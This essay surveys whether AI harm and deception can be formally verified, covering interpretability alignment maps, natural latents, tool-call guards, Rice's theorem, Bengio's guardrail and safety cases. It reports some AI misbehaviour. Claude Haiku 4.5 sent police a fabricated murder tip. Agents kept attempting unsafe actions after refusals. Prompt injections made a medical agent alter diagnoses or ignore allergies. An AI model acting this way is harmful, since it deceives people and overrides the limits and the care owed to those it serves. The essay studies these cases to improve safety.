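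Their other case is more worrying because the feature was plausible. Llama 3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, gets over 99 per cent of two-digit additions right. The method taught in schools uses a variable for whether to carry a one, so a researcher might expect to find it in the model. Rotations couldn't find it, but a slightly more flexible linear map could. For example, copying the "carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and the map produced such changes with high accuracy. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions the map had found, the model still got 98.8 per cent right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. This is strong evidence that the model barely relies on the feature that seemed to control its answers, but it isn't proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

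Deleting the proposed variable is therefore one way to check that it is real. Another check is to see where ordinary inputs lie before anyone intervenes on the network. With a genuine feature, such as agreement between a plural subject and its verb, they already lie in the region that produces the matching output. With the parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. The same checks could expose a variable wrongly identified as deception, such as one that links "this conversation involves a secret" to "produce a false sentence" in a model that never connects the two.

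### Which maps should count

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that a network implements an algorithm if some alignment map makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network, however strange the map. Their reason is that someone who has the map can control the network, because they can change one variable of the algorithm, leave the others alone and know what the network will do.

Geiger and colleagues do not think that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs, after further training, and on tasks that nobody has fully defined. For example, if a child has learned to compare shapes and faces by checking each pair and then comparing the results, she should be able to do the same with arrows once she can tell up from down. An algorithm supports such predictions only if its variables match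 the way the network works. They therefore let the choice of maps depend on the system and the purpose of the explanation. They see some reason to prefer linear maps, since later layers can easily use information in that form, but they don't require linearity.

Some evidence supports Geiger and colleagues. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its score was low. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would answer correctly on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira. They are less convincing when they suggest that the maps in the triviality theorem are too complicated to learn. This was true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but flexible maps for the other algorithms were easy to learn.

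For safety, prediction on new inputs is a better standard than a high score, but it has two weaknesses. Parasite features also scored well on held-out test inputs, so a map can generalise to similar cases and still be spurious. And, as with tests of behaviour, testers may be unable to produce convincing versions of the inputs that matter most.

The score is also an average, whereas a safety proof must cover every case. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that follows the simple model except on one pair of different objects, which it treats as matching. We can say that the network follows the simple model but misrepresents that pair, or that it follows a more complicated model that includes the exception. The simple model may be the better explanation, but a proof has to include the exception. If the simple model predicts the results of 99 per cent of swaps, a theorem about that model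 does not cover the remaining 1 per cent.

The word "misrepresents" also matters for deception. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something: the part carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the part can be wrong. A belief the assistant could never get wrong would not be a belief in this sense. The "carry" feature in Llama meets the first condition, but the model apparently does not use the information, since it adds almost as well without the feature. Alignment scores alone do not show that a system uses the information.

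### Concerns stated in someone else's variables

So far, the researcher has known which variable to look for. But "harmed" and "deceived" are concepts in people's models of the world, and an AI system's model may use different concepts.

In the opening example of *The Pointers Problem*, an AI tries to learn what someone wants by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. In one of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a remote country that the pictures don't show. The person doesn't rank that world any lower, although they would prefer a world without the genocide. Their preference concerns *latent variables* in their model of the world, which are the parts that explain what they observe but aren't observed themselves. The pointers problem is to find out what, if anything, in the AI's model corresponds to these variables.

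A user's wish not to be deceived has the same form. She wants her beliefs to be true, including those she will never check, so her ratings of an assistant's answers are an unreliable guide to whether it deceives her.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* shows that the difficulty remains even for a goal that seems clear. Suppose we want an AI with unlimited computing power to make as much diamond as possible, and we define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. This definition could fail because we don't know what carbon is ultimately made of, or because we don't know how the AI's model represents carbon. Rewarding the AI for pictures of diamonds wouldn't solve the problem, since it could put pictures in front of its camera.

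Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build the AI so that every world it can represent consists of indivisible atoms, and they write a rule that counts diamonds in any such world. When the AI observes the results of nuclear experiments, the simplest world it can represent that fits them contains a huge computer, made of indivisible atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and controls what the camera shows. The AI then tries to maximise diamond in the world outside the simulation, and it is unclear what that would lead it to do in the real world.

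A person would simply decide that carbon atoms had turned out to be nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and offers no formula for it. Arbital also expects the problem to arise long before an AI discovers new physics, because an AI may find a more efficient way to represent familiar things. A medical assistant might replace "the patient is in pain" with a hundred numbers that predict her behaviour better. The word "pain" in a specification would then no longer refer to anything in the assistant's model, and the company would have to decide which combination of the numbers counts as pain.

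Such a decision may involve values as well as facts. Once the AI knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more than ordinary carbon, can form a diamond. Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Scientists can describe the chimpanzee's brain in detail, but that doesn't settle how much we should care about the chimpanzee. Similarly, a detailed account of an assistant's internal states might leave open whether a half-formed tendency to mislead counts as an intention.

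### When a variable is guaranteed to carry over

Translation often succeeds in practice. Young children learn a new word from a few examples, and researchers find many human concepts inside neural networks. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when translation is guaranteed to succeed. They consider two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but each explain the connection between them with their own latent variables. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knows the values of Bob's variables could work out the values of hers, whatever variables Bob uses.

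She can be sure if and only if her variable meets two conditions:

1. *Mediation*: once we know the variable, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
2. *Redundancy*: we can work out the variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can estimate it accurately from any sizeable region of the gas, and once we know it, knowing the detailed state of one region barely helps us predict the state of another region some distance away.

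The set-up already requires mediation, because Alice's and Bob's variables must each fully explain the connection between X₁ and X₂. Redundancy is necessary because Bob might use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, and Alice can recover her variable in both cases only if X₁ and X₂ are each enough to determine it. Redundancy is also sufficient, because any information that appears in both X₁ and X₂ must also be in whatever variable Bob uses to explain their connection.

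An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value. Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents do not always exist and that interesting ones are usually approximate. Their theorems also cover approximate latents. If the mediation error is ε₁ bits and the redundancy error is at most ε₂ bits, the uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains once we know Bob's is at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits.

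In the five-state example, about 27 per cent of unharmed users were misinformed in the long run, which leaves 0.84 bits of uncertainty about whether a particular unharmed user is misinformed. Suppose X₁ is what she writes to the assistant, X₂ is the doses she takes, and each reveals whether she is misinformed with 90 per cent accuracy. Each then leaves 0.41 bits of uncertainty. Even if mediation is perfect, the bound is 0.82 bits, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. With 99 per cent accuracy, the bound falls to 0.15 bits, which would be useful, but a false belief that shows in almost everything the user writes and does would be easy to detect anyway.

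An intention to deceive is an even worse candidate. A successful deceiver doesn't reveal the intention in what it says, so we can't infer it from the statements alone, and redundancy fails. Redundancy could hold if X₁ and X₂ were instead two sets of activations, since each set might clearly reveal the intention even though the text doesn't. The theorem would then guarantee a translation into any other model that made the same predictions about those activations and fully explained the connection between them. But people don't ordinarily think of deception in terms of activations, so researchers would still have to show that this variable is what people mean by "deception".

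Some physical harms are more promising. Serious liver damage affects blood tests and many other measurements, and a doctor can often diagnose it from any of several. It is still doubtful that liver damage satisfies mediation, because age and other illnesses also make the measurements correlate. "Worse off than she would otherwise have been" fails redundancy, because how the patient would have fared under the default can't be determined from any measurement of her.

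### Whether networks have levels of their own

An alignment map can find a useful variable only if the network has variables that predict its behaviour without all the underlying detail. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, 2025) sets a similar standard for claims of emergence in language models. In complexity science, a higher-level property is emergent when a description with far fewer variables can replace the detailed mechanism. A sudden improvement on a benchmark as models grow larger does not meet this standard by itself, because it shows a change in output but not that a simpler description of the network's workings has become available.

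By this standard, researchers have good evidence of intermediate levels in some small networks on narrow tasks, such as the network trained to compare pairs. Geiger and colleagues also cite studies that used linear maps to locate variables for arithmetic, sentiment and factual recall in language models. These studies are encouraging, but a parasite feature could also produce a high score under a linear map, so each claim needs further checks. Linear maps also fail on some small networks trained to repeat sequences, because these networks store each symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a magnitude, and no rotation can separate the two.

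Training seems to make simple descriptions more accurate. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested, the flexible maps scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. The scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance. This suggests that a linearly readable variable develops as the model learns the task, although Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this inference. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have been doing part of the task.

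A model whose outputs follow a regular pattern may not produce them by a familiar mechanism. When Llama adds, its answers follow the laws of arithmetic almost perfectly, but the best candidate for a "carry" variable turned out to be spurious. Llama may use other intermediate variables that nobody has thought to look for. If a model can add without a carry variable, it might also deceive without a variable that represents the intention to deceive.

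The methods described so far start with a simple model that a person has proposed. A February 2026 proposal for *scale-aware interpretability* would instead use renormalisation to look for levels of description in the network itself. This could in principle show which differences between activations stop mattering at a coarser scale, and so why certain variables are enough to predict the output.

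This is a plan for research, and the analogy with physics has gaps. Physicists can group magnets in a row with their neighbours, but the units in a layer of a network have no such order, so researchers would need another basis for grouping them. They would also have to show that the variables that survive predict one another, and that some combination of them corresponds to the safety property. A procedure that keeps the features with the largest effect on typical outputs might discard the cause of a rare deception, which a safety proof would need to keep.

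## Stating a simpler property at the points where an AI acts

Researchers cannot yet reliably find a variable for deception inside a large network, so developers who want a checkable rule usually write it about what the system does to the outside world. An AI agent acts by calling tools, for example to request a payment, delete a file or send a command to a motor. The rules concern these calls, the permissions they require, or physical quantities such as speed and force.

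### Why this level has laws

A payment service, for example, might keep a ledger of every balance and approval. The same ledger can be stored on different chips, at different memory addresses and with slightly different circuit voltages. These details make up the micro-state, and the contents of the ledger are the macro-state. When a call comes in to pay 300 from an account that holds 1,000, every micro-state with that ledger should move to one in which the account holds 700.

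Engineers have worked hard to make this true. Circuits ignore small differences in voltage and restore each signal to a standard value. Memory chips in servers store extra digits that reveal and correct small errors, and a database completes a transaction entirely or not at all. The grouping meshes because people built in these safeguards and threw away the designs in which it failed. Exceptions remain, since programs contain bugs and a stray particle can flip a bit, but engineers can estimate how often hardware faults occur and add protection where the risk is too high.

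The agent's next call depends on the network and the conversation, and the ledger's laws do not predict it. A safety proof does not need that prediction if it covers every call the agent could make, which is a simple over-approximation of the agent. A program called a *guard* stands between the agent and its tools and carries out only the calls that the rules permit. If the guard works correctly and every call passes through it, the rules hold for any agent, including one trained to break them.

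### A payment rule in full

Suppose a company requires every payment above 500 to have a recorded approval, given beforehand by an authorised person for that specific payment.

Let p stand for one particular payment, with its payee and amount. Lₚ is true at the step when p takes place, if p is above 500. Aₚ is true at the step when an authorised approval of p enters the record. In temporal logic the rule is that, for every payment p,

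G(Lₚ → O Aₚ).

G means "at every step", the arrow means "if … then", and O means "once", that is, at this step or an earlier one.

A checker can apply this rule by keeping one bit for each payment. The bit starts at 0 and changes to 1 when an approval arrives. When the agent proposes a payment, the checker reads only the amount and the bit, so it doesn't have to reread the whole history.

| Step | Event | Payments approved so far | Decision |
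|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent proposes payment A, of 300 | None | Allow, because 300 is not above 500 |
| 2 | A manager approves payment B, of 900 | B | None needed |
| 3 | The agent proposes payment B | B | Allow |
| 4 | The agent proposes payment C, of 700 | B | Refuse, because nobody has approved C |
| 5 | The agent proposes payment B again | B | Allow |

Step 5 is probably a mistake, since the manager meant to approve one payment of 900, not two. The checker has applied the formula correctly, so the fault lies in the formula. A stricter version is

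G(Lₚ → Y(¬Lₚ S Aₚ)).

Here ¬ means "not", Y means "at the previous step" and S means "since". The part in brackets is true if someone has approved p and the company has not paid p since then. It is true at step 3, but false at step 5 because of the payment at step 3.

A smaller mistake would be to leave out the subscripts and write G(L → O A), where L is any large payment and A is any approval. This formula is well formed and reads almost the same in English, but it would allow payment C at step 4 because the manager had already approved B. Even the strict version applies to each payment separately, so a company that wants to limit the total would need another rule about the running sum.

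### How well agents work under such rules

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed research on writing, checking and enforcing rules for agents based on language models. They searched six databases in May 2026 for work published since 2022, screened 71 records and kept 38 studies. Using GRADE, a scale that medical reviewers use, they rated the evidence "moderate" for two of nine main claims and "very low" for the other seven. A repeat search in September found ten eligible studies that the first search had missed, although they were already available in May.

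They identify the main bottleneck as translating people's requirements from ordinary language into formulas. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language for planning. Its output was grammatical 96.1 per cent of the time but kept the original meaning only 24.8 per cent of the time. The best model trained specially for the task kept the meaning 34.2 per cent of the time.

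GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models probably do better. Planning problems also differ from safety rules, so these figures don't give the error rate for rules like the one about payments. But they show that grammatical output is poor evidence of a correct translation. A checker using the formula without subscripts would report no violation when the company paid C without approval.

If a developer fixes an agent's workflow in advance, a program can check every path through it before the agent starts. One tool in the survey checked 18 workflows this way, and 55 per cent failed a rule about human approval. The check takes less than a second even for a workflow with 5,000 steps. But many agents decide what to do as they go along, so a guard has to check each call as it arrives, before the agent's next steps are known.

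Refusing unsafe calls does not ensure that the agent finishes its work safely. Dantas and colleagues measure this with the *safe success rate*, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. In one study, two fairly small open-weight models carried out simulated customer transactions. The guard blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the safe success rate was below 5 per cent. After a refusal, the agents tended to try other unsafe actions instead of looking for a permitted way to do the task.

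The other 95 per cent of tasks did not necessarily cause harm, because a task that the agent never finishes also counts as a failure. Nobody has replicated the figures, and the survey gives them its lowest rating for certainty. Other evidence suggests that results depend heavily on what the guard does besides refusing. When a model starts writing a forbidden call, a system called Agent-C steers it towards a permitted one before it finishes. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent.

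### A guard with proofs in Lean

A guard is a program too, and it may contain mistakes of its own. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, removed one class of mistakes by writing a guard in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The guard reads the current state from the company's own records and does not rely on what the agent or a webpage asserts. It allows a call only if four conditions hold:

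1. At least one permit covers the action.
2. Every requirement that applies to the action is met.
3. No prohibition applies to it.
4. None of the data needed for the decision is missing or malformed.

The rules can refer to the past with "once", "previous" and "since", so they can express the payment rule. A customer's confirmation covers one exact action and works only once, which would prevent the double payment at step 5.

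Sankar and colleagues proved that, for every rule and every history, the program gives the same answer as the mathematical definition of the formula. Lean checks the proof when someone builds the policy, so individual calls need no new proof. So no forbidden call can take effect, provided that the records are accurate and every call that matters passes through the guard. The proof doesn't cover whether the rules match what the company meant. For the tests, an AI tool drafted the rules from written policies, and people corrected them by hand.

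The main test used 278 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company, with five models from the Qwen family. Without the guard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something. With the guard they made none, as the theorem implies. The guard's effect on ordinary work is more informative, because no theorem could have predicted it. The agents completed 72.7 per cent of tasks without the guard and 70.9 per cent when the guard explained its refusals, a difference that may be due to chance. When the guard refused without explanation, they completed 68.9 per cent, a statistically significant drop.

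This is a much smaller loss than in the study with a safe success rate below 5 per cent, though the two studies used different models, rules and measures. Explanations seem to help, since agents that received them later met the missing requirement and carried out 9.1 per cent of the refused actions, compared with 5.5 per cent for agents that received none.

A language model judged the conversations against the original written policies. It flagged 9.7 per cent of them without a guard and still flagged 6.5 per cent under the guard with explanations. Some of these flags were the judge's errors, and others concerned requirements that nobody had put into Lean.

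A second benchmark tested attacks in which someone gives the agent malicious instructions. The guard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent. But the researchers had given the agents permission only to read information, so the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. Telecom tasks rarely required changes, and the agents completed about 75 per cent of the legitimate ones with or without the guard.

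In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, the guard let through no calls that changed anything, and the harm was in what the agent wrote. Against a medical agent, the attacks that still succeeded 21 to 37 per cent of the time included ones that manipulated a diagnosis or made the agent ignore a patient's allergies. These harms matter most for the medical assistant in the regulator's request, and a guard on tool calls does not address them.

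### From the rule to the harm

Even where harm does come from a tool call, the rule is only a stand-in for it. The probability of harm is the sum of two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm, and the rule is broken) + P(harm, and the rule is kept).

A proof that the rule always holds reduces the first part to zero but does not change the second. Suppose fraudsters induce the agent to request 1,000 payments above 500, and managers spot 95 per cent of the frauds. The company then makes 50 fraudulent payments, all of which comply with the rule. The 95 per cent rate depends on the managers, so someone has to measure it, and it may change. If the agent sends them hundreds of routine requests a day, they may start approving requests without reading them.

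A stand-in can also miss a kind of harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists several kinds of unintended behaviour by the company's model Claude, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was Claude Haiku 4.5, and its job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

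Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip and the model's instructions. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The instructions forbade it to buy anything, open or log in to an account, give out personal data, or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

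The model typed text into a box and pressed a button, as people do when they search a library catalogue, and a real witness might have written the same words. The message was wrong because the model had seen nobody, and because the police and the victim's family would take a tip as testimony. A description of the tool call includes the site's address and the text of the message, but not whether the text is true or what people will do if they believe it.

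Software can check most of the restrictions in those instructions, such as the ban on purchases, fairly directly. A person might well say that the ban on "anything destructive" covered a false murder tip, but a checker can't apply that ban until someone defines "destructive", which is as hard as defining harm.

A ban on submitting any form would have prevented the tip, but also most of the useful things an agent can do on a website, much as read-only permission did in the Lean experiment. A list of approved sites would be less restrictive, but someone would have to judge in advance what each form means to the people who receive it. Anthropic responded with a broad restriction. Bot Mutiny reports that the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

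### Limits in hardware

Some robot developers may not want to rely on software at all. Young (2025) argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that no specification of harm can be complete and that checking a specification is too hard, so engineers should also limit what a machine can physically do.

The argument about checking concerns whether an AI system can verify that it has understood its instructions. In Young's simplified version, the instructions contain ambiguous terms, each with two possible meanings, and constraints on which meanings can be combined. Thirty terms give more than a billion combinations. Young proves that deciding whether any combination satisfies all the constraints is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This is a weaker barrier than Young suggests, because NP-completeness concerns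 the hardest cases, and engineers routinely solve large practical problems of the same type. An AI system might also ask what an ambiguous term means.

The case for hardware limits doesn't depend on either argument. Young compares them to a circuit breaker, which trips when the current is too high, whatever any software is doing. Similar devices could limit a robot's speed, force and reach. The energy of a moving arm is ½mv², where m is its effective mass and v its speed. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms carries 20 joules at 2 metres per second, but only about 0.3 joules at 0.25 metres per second. If a mechanical governor holds the arm to the lower speed, neither a software error nor a malicious instruction can make it hit someone with 20 joules. The laws that connect speed to energy are as dependable as any that engineers use. Young presents the idea as work in progress and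 has not yet built or tested such a system.

The circuit breaker also shows that a physical limit can leave some dangers uncovered. A typical household breaker protects the wiring from fire by tripping somewhere above 15 amperes. It doesn't protect people from shock, because a tenth of an ampere through the heart can kill. For that, electricians fit a different device, which compares the current flowing out with the current flowing back and in many countries trips at a difference of 0.03 amperes. Engineers could design this device because they knew which physical quantity was linked to the injury and roughly how much of it was dangerous.

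Many harms have no such quantity. A robot that moves too slowly to bruise anyone can still hand a patient the wrong medicine. A surgical robot needs enough force to cut, which is also enough to wound. An assistant that only writes has no speed or force to limit. Hardware could disconnect it from the network or restrict how much it sends, but a message with the wrong dose takes no more power to transmit than one with the right dose.

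## What follows if harm and deception have no lawful level

A limit on a robot's speed or a rule about payments blocks some routes to harm and leaves others open. Someone might conclude that no proof can ever cover harm or deception as such. The argument would go as follows:

1. To guarantee that an AI system will not harm or deceive anyone, someone has to predict what will happen when people use it.
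2. A prediction needs laws, or at least bounds, at some level of description.
3. Harm and deception belong to no level that has them.
4. Therefore nobody can guarantee that an AI system will not harm or deceive anyone.

### Which premises are weakest

The premise that a guarantee needs a prediction is hard to reject, because a proof that no user will come to harm is a statement about the future. Even the proof for a guard on tool calls, which covers anything the agent might request, predicts what the guard will do with each request. A commercial guarantee can be different, since a manufacturer can promise to pay for repairs without knowing whether the product will fail. The premise that predictions need laws or bounds is also sound, because without either, nothing about the present would limit what could happen next.

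The claim that harm and deception belong to no lawful level is weaker, and the argument also depends on the unstated assumption that a prediction needs laws at the level of the thing predicted. A prediction does need laws at some level, but that level can be a different one. An engineer can calculate how much force a particular padlock will withstand, though there is little general theory of locked things. The laws that govern an overdose are about doses and livers, not harm. If a dispenser physically cannot release more than a safe dose each day, its maker can rule out one route to an overdose without any laws of harm.

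The claim that harm and deception have no lawful level is a universal negative, and much of the evidence for it is that nobody has found such a level. The claim is plausible for harm as a whole, because different harms develop so differently. It is less certain for deception, because researchers may yet find variables that predict the behavior of language models as accurately as beliefs and aims predict the behavior of people.

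A narrower argument, about a guarantee against harm of every kind, avoids these weaknesses:

1. Such a guarantee must cover every route by which the system could cause harm.
2. Covering every route takes either laws of harm in general, or a complete list of routes with laws or bounds for each.
3. Harm in general has no such laws, and nobody can show that a list of routes is complete for a system that talks to the public about any subject.
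4. Therefore nobody can at present give such a guarantee for a system of this kind.

This version is much harder to answer, and aviation gives it some support. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, the step that checks a system against its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to an earlier step, in which engineers check that the requirements cover all the hazards. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. If aircraft engineers sometimes miss a route to harm, the developers of a general-purpose assistant will probably miss more. But flying is very safe, so an incomplete list of hazards can be enough to make harm rare. The narrower argument also does not rule out guarantees against particular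 listed harms.

### Why undecidability is a different problem

People sometimes reach a similar conclusion from *Rice's theorem* (Henry Gordon Rice, 1953), which covers properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. To see why, suppose an algorithm could decide whether any program is safe, and count a program that never outputs anything as safe. For any program M, we can build a new program that runs M, discards its output, and does something unsafe if M stops. The new program is unsafe exactly when M stops, so we could use the algorithm to decide whether M stops. Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can do this for every M.

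*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to systems that can carry out any computation and rewrite their own code without restriction. No algorithm can certify all such systems over unlimited inputs, and none can certify a safety property across all possible finite hardware. The paper accepts that exhaustive search can settle the question for one fixed, finite system, though the search may take impossibly long. It then treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. Whether a program and its successor are both safe or both unsafe is also a property of what the program computes, so the theorem applies again.

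Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a system already known to be safe will still be safe after its next update, but this does not follow from the theorem. In the paper's own example, a program has the required property if it answers every input, and the update makes it answer at most one. Every program that has the property loses it, so an algorithm that always predicts the loss is right about all of them. The difficulty in the theorem comes from not knowing whether a program has the property before the update. The conclusion does hold for some other updates, such as one that opens a system to a new kind of request, because no algorithm can decide what an arbitrary program will do with such a request.

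The paper also proves that any verifier that checks finitely many test inputs, and accepts every system that passes them all, will wrongly accept some evolving system. But such a verifier checks only the system's outputs. A verifier that reads the program can sometimes cover infinitely many inputs at once. For example, if the last line of a program replaces any number above 500 with 0, that line is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 500.

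Undecidability and the lack of a lawful level can each occur without the other. In the five-state example, the unharmed/harmed grouping had no law of its own, yet simple arithmetic could answer any question about a user's risk. The cellular automaton rule 110 has coarse descriptions with exact laws, but no algorithm can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. Rice's theorem assumes a precisely defined property of a program's outputs. Harm also depends on the user, so the theorem does not apply to it until someone has defined harm and supplied a world model.

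The standard reply to Rice's theorem is that engineers need to verify the system they build, not every possible program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that engineers can build infinitely many provably aligned systems from a finite set of proven operations. They recommend building the guarantee into the architecture and requiring the system to stop after finitely many steps. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this does not certify what the system may become if it modifies itself. A developer can address this by accepting only updates that come with a computer-checkable proof of safety. The system must then forgo safe improvements that nobody can prove safe, which Gumbau Mezquita counts as a loss of generality.

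That seems an acceptable loss for a payment system. It is less clear that the reply helps with today's language models, because developers train them instead of assembling them from proven parts. The immediate obstacles for these models are their size and the lack of a definition to check them against.

### Making the world regular

One response to the lack of a lawful level is to create one. Papineau argued that selection can do this, and design and institutions can too. For example, people can buy the same goods with a coin or a bank balance partly because banks exchange one for the other on demand.

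Bloomfield and Rushby defend the engineering version of this idea. Engineers may constrain the world to fit their models, for instance by making every part of a system act at fixed times. In a nuclear plant, engineers define a safe region of pressure, temperature and flow, and a separate protection system can keep the plant inside it. They can then reason about safety without following everything that happens in the core.

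A health service could similarly limit a medical assistant to a list of well-understood medicines, give it each user's record of allergies and prescriptions, and have a pharmacist confirm every change of dose. Each condition removes a source of variation that would otherwise make the prediction unreliable.

Institutions can also make some statements easier to check for deception. In the European Union, a solid food sold as "low fat" may contain at most 3 grams of fat per 100 grams. Anyone with a laboratory can check that claim without knowing what the seller believes or intends.

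Regulating the words does not prevent every deception, because a shopper may still wrongly conclude that a low-fat biscuit full of sugar is healthy. The restrictions also make a system less useful, especially to people with unusual needs. And the regularity lasts only as long as someone maintains it. A bank balance, for example, may no longer be worth the same as cash when the bank fails. This response works best where harm has to pass through a few points that an institution already controls, such as a pharmacy, and worst for open-ended conversation.

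### Leaving the predicate to a judge

A developer can also let a judge decide what counts as harm, and prove a property relative to the judge's decisions. The judge may be a person, like the manager who approves payments, or a machine. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed version with a machine judge. The paper's Predictor estimates the probability of statements in ordinary language, given its training data. The data separate what is true from what someone said, so a dubious claim in a book is entered as "the author wrote this". The Predictor is *disinterested*, meaning that training never rewards it for what happens after people receive its predictions.

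Bengio and colleagues do not define harm. The designer names a harmful event H in ordinary language, and the Predictor can allow for several interpretations. Before a prediction is released, a guardrail uses the Predictor to compare the chance of H if the prediction is released with the chance if it is withheld. The guardrail withholds the prediction if release would raise the log-odds of H, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of H, by a set amount or more. For example, raising the chance of H from 1 to 2 per cent raises the log-odds by about 0.7, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the prediction.

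The main theorem concerns the risk that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one whose use would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit in spite of the guardrail. It states that

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

We define R by sorting the Predictors that random initialisation could produce into groups with similar training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share of them. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

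The proof takes only a few lines, but showing that R and C are small is difficult. Bengio and colleagues argue that an event such as an escape from human oversight would require many coordinated false reassurances from the Predictor. Random errors would rarely line up this way, and training does not reward such coordination. This is plausible, but the paper acknowledges that nobody can directly compute either number in practice.

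By design, the theorem does not cover harms that a single mistake can cause, misuse, or honest errors due to a lack of data. The guardrail might still catch the medical assistant's most likely harm, one wrong dose in one message, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Small risks can also add up. If ten releases each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.4, each would stay below a threshold of 0.5, but together they would raise a 1 per cent risk to about 36 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a separate check on the whole course of use.

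The paper also concedes that finding a description of H that withstands optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. It argues that H can be imperfect because H affects only the guardrail and the analysis, not what the Predictor learns. This is a good answer for the Predictor alone, but it is less reassuring if someone builds an agent that optimises against the guardrail. The paper leaves the safety of such agents to other work.

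### Arguing from evidence instead of proving

Other safety-critical industries use a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They rarely prove that a whole system is safe. A safety case can include proofs, but it also has to justify their assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, think the guaranteed safe AI framework covers only three of the eight steps in critical-systems engineering. They think it leaves out the search for hazards, the check that the requirements cover them, and the overall case, which they consider the steps most likely to fail.

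A safety case still needs a statement of what it is supposed to show. Google DeepMind published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that such harm would require both situational awareness and the stealth of a highly skilled human, and that tests showed the model did not have both.

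*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the case never defined "severe harm". In other work, DeepMind had left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to supply their own definition, a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also found no description of the whole system, so it was unclear whether the claim covered just the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards.

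The missing definition affects one of the review's objections. The reviewers cite two accidents to show that severe harm does not require stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Only the CrowdStrike accident clearly meets the reviewers' threshold, but one good counterexample is enough. The reviewers also judged that DeepMind's tests gave only weak support to the claim that the model lacked these abilities in actual use. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

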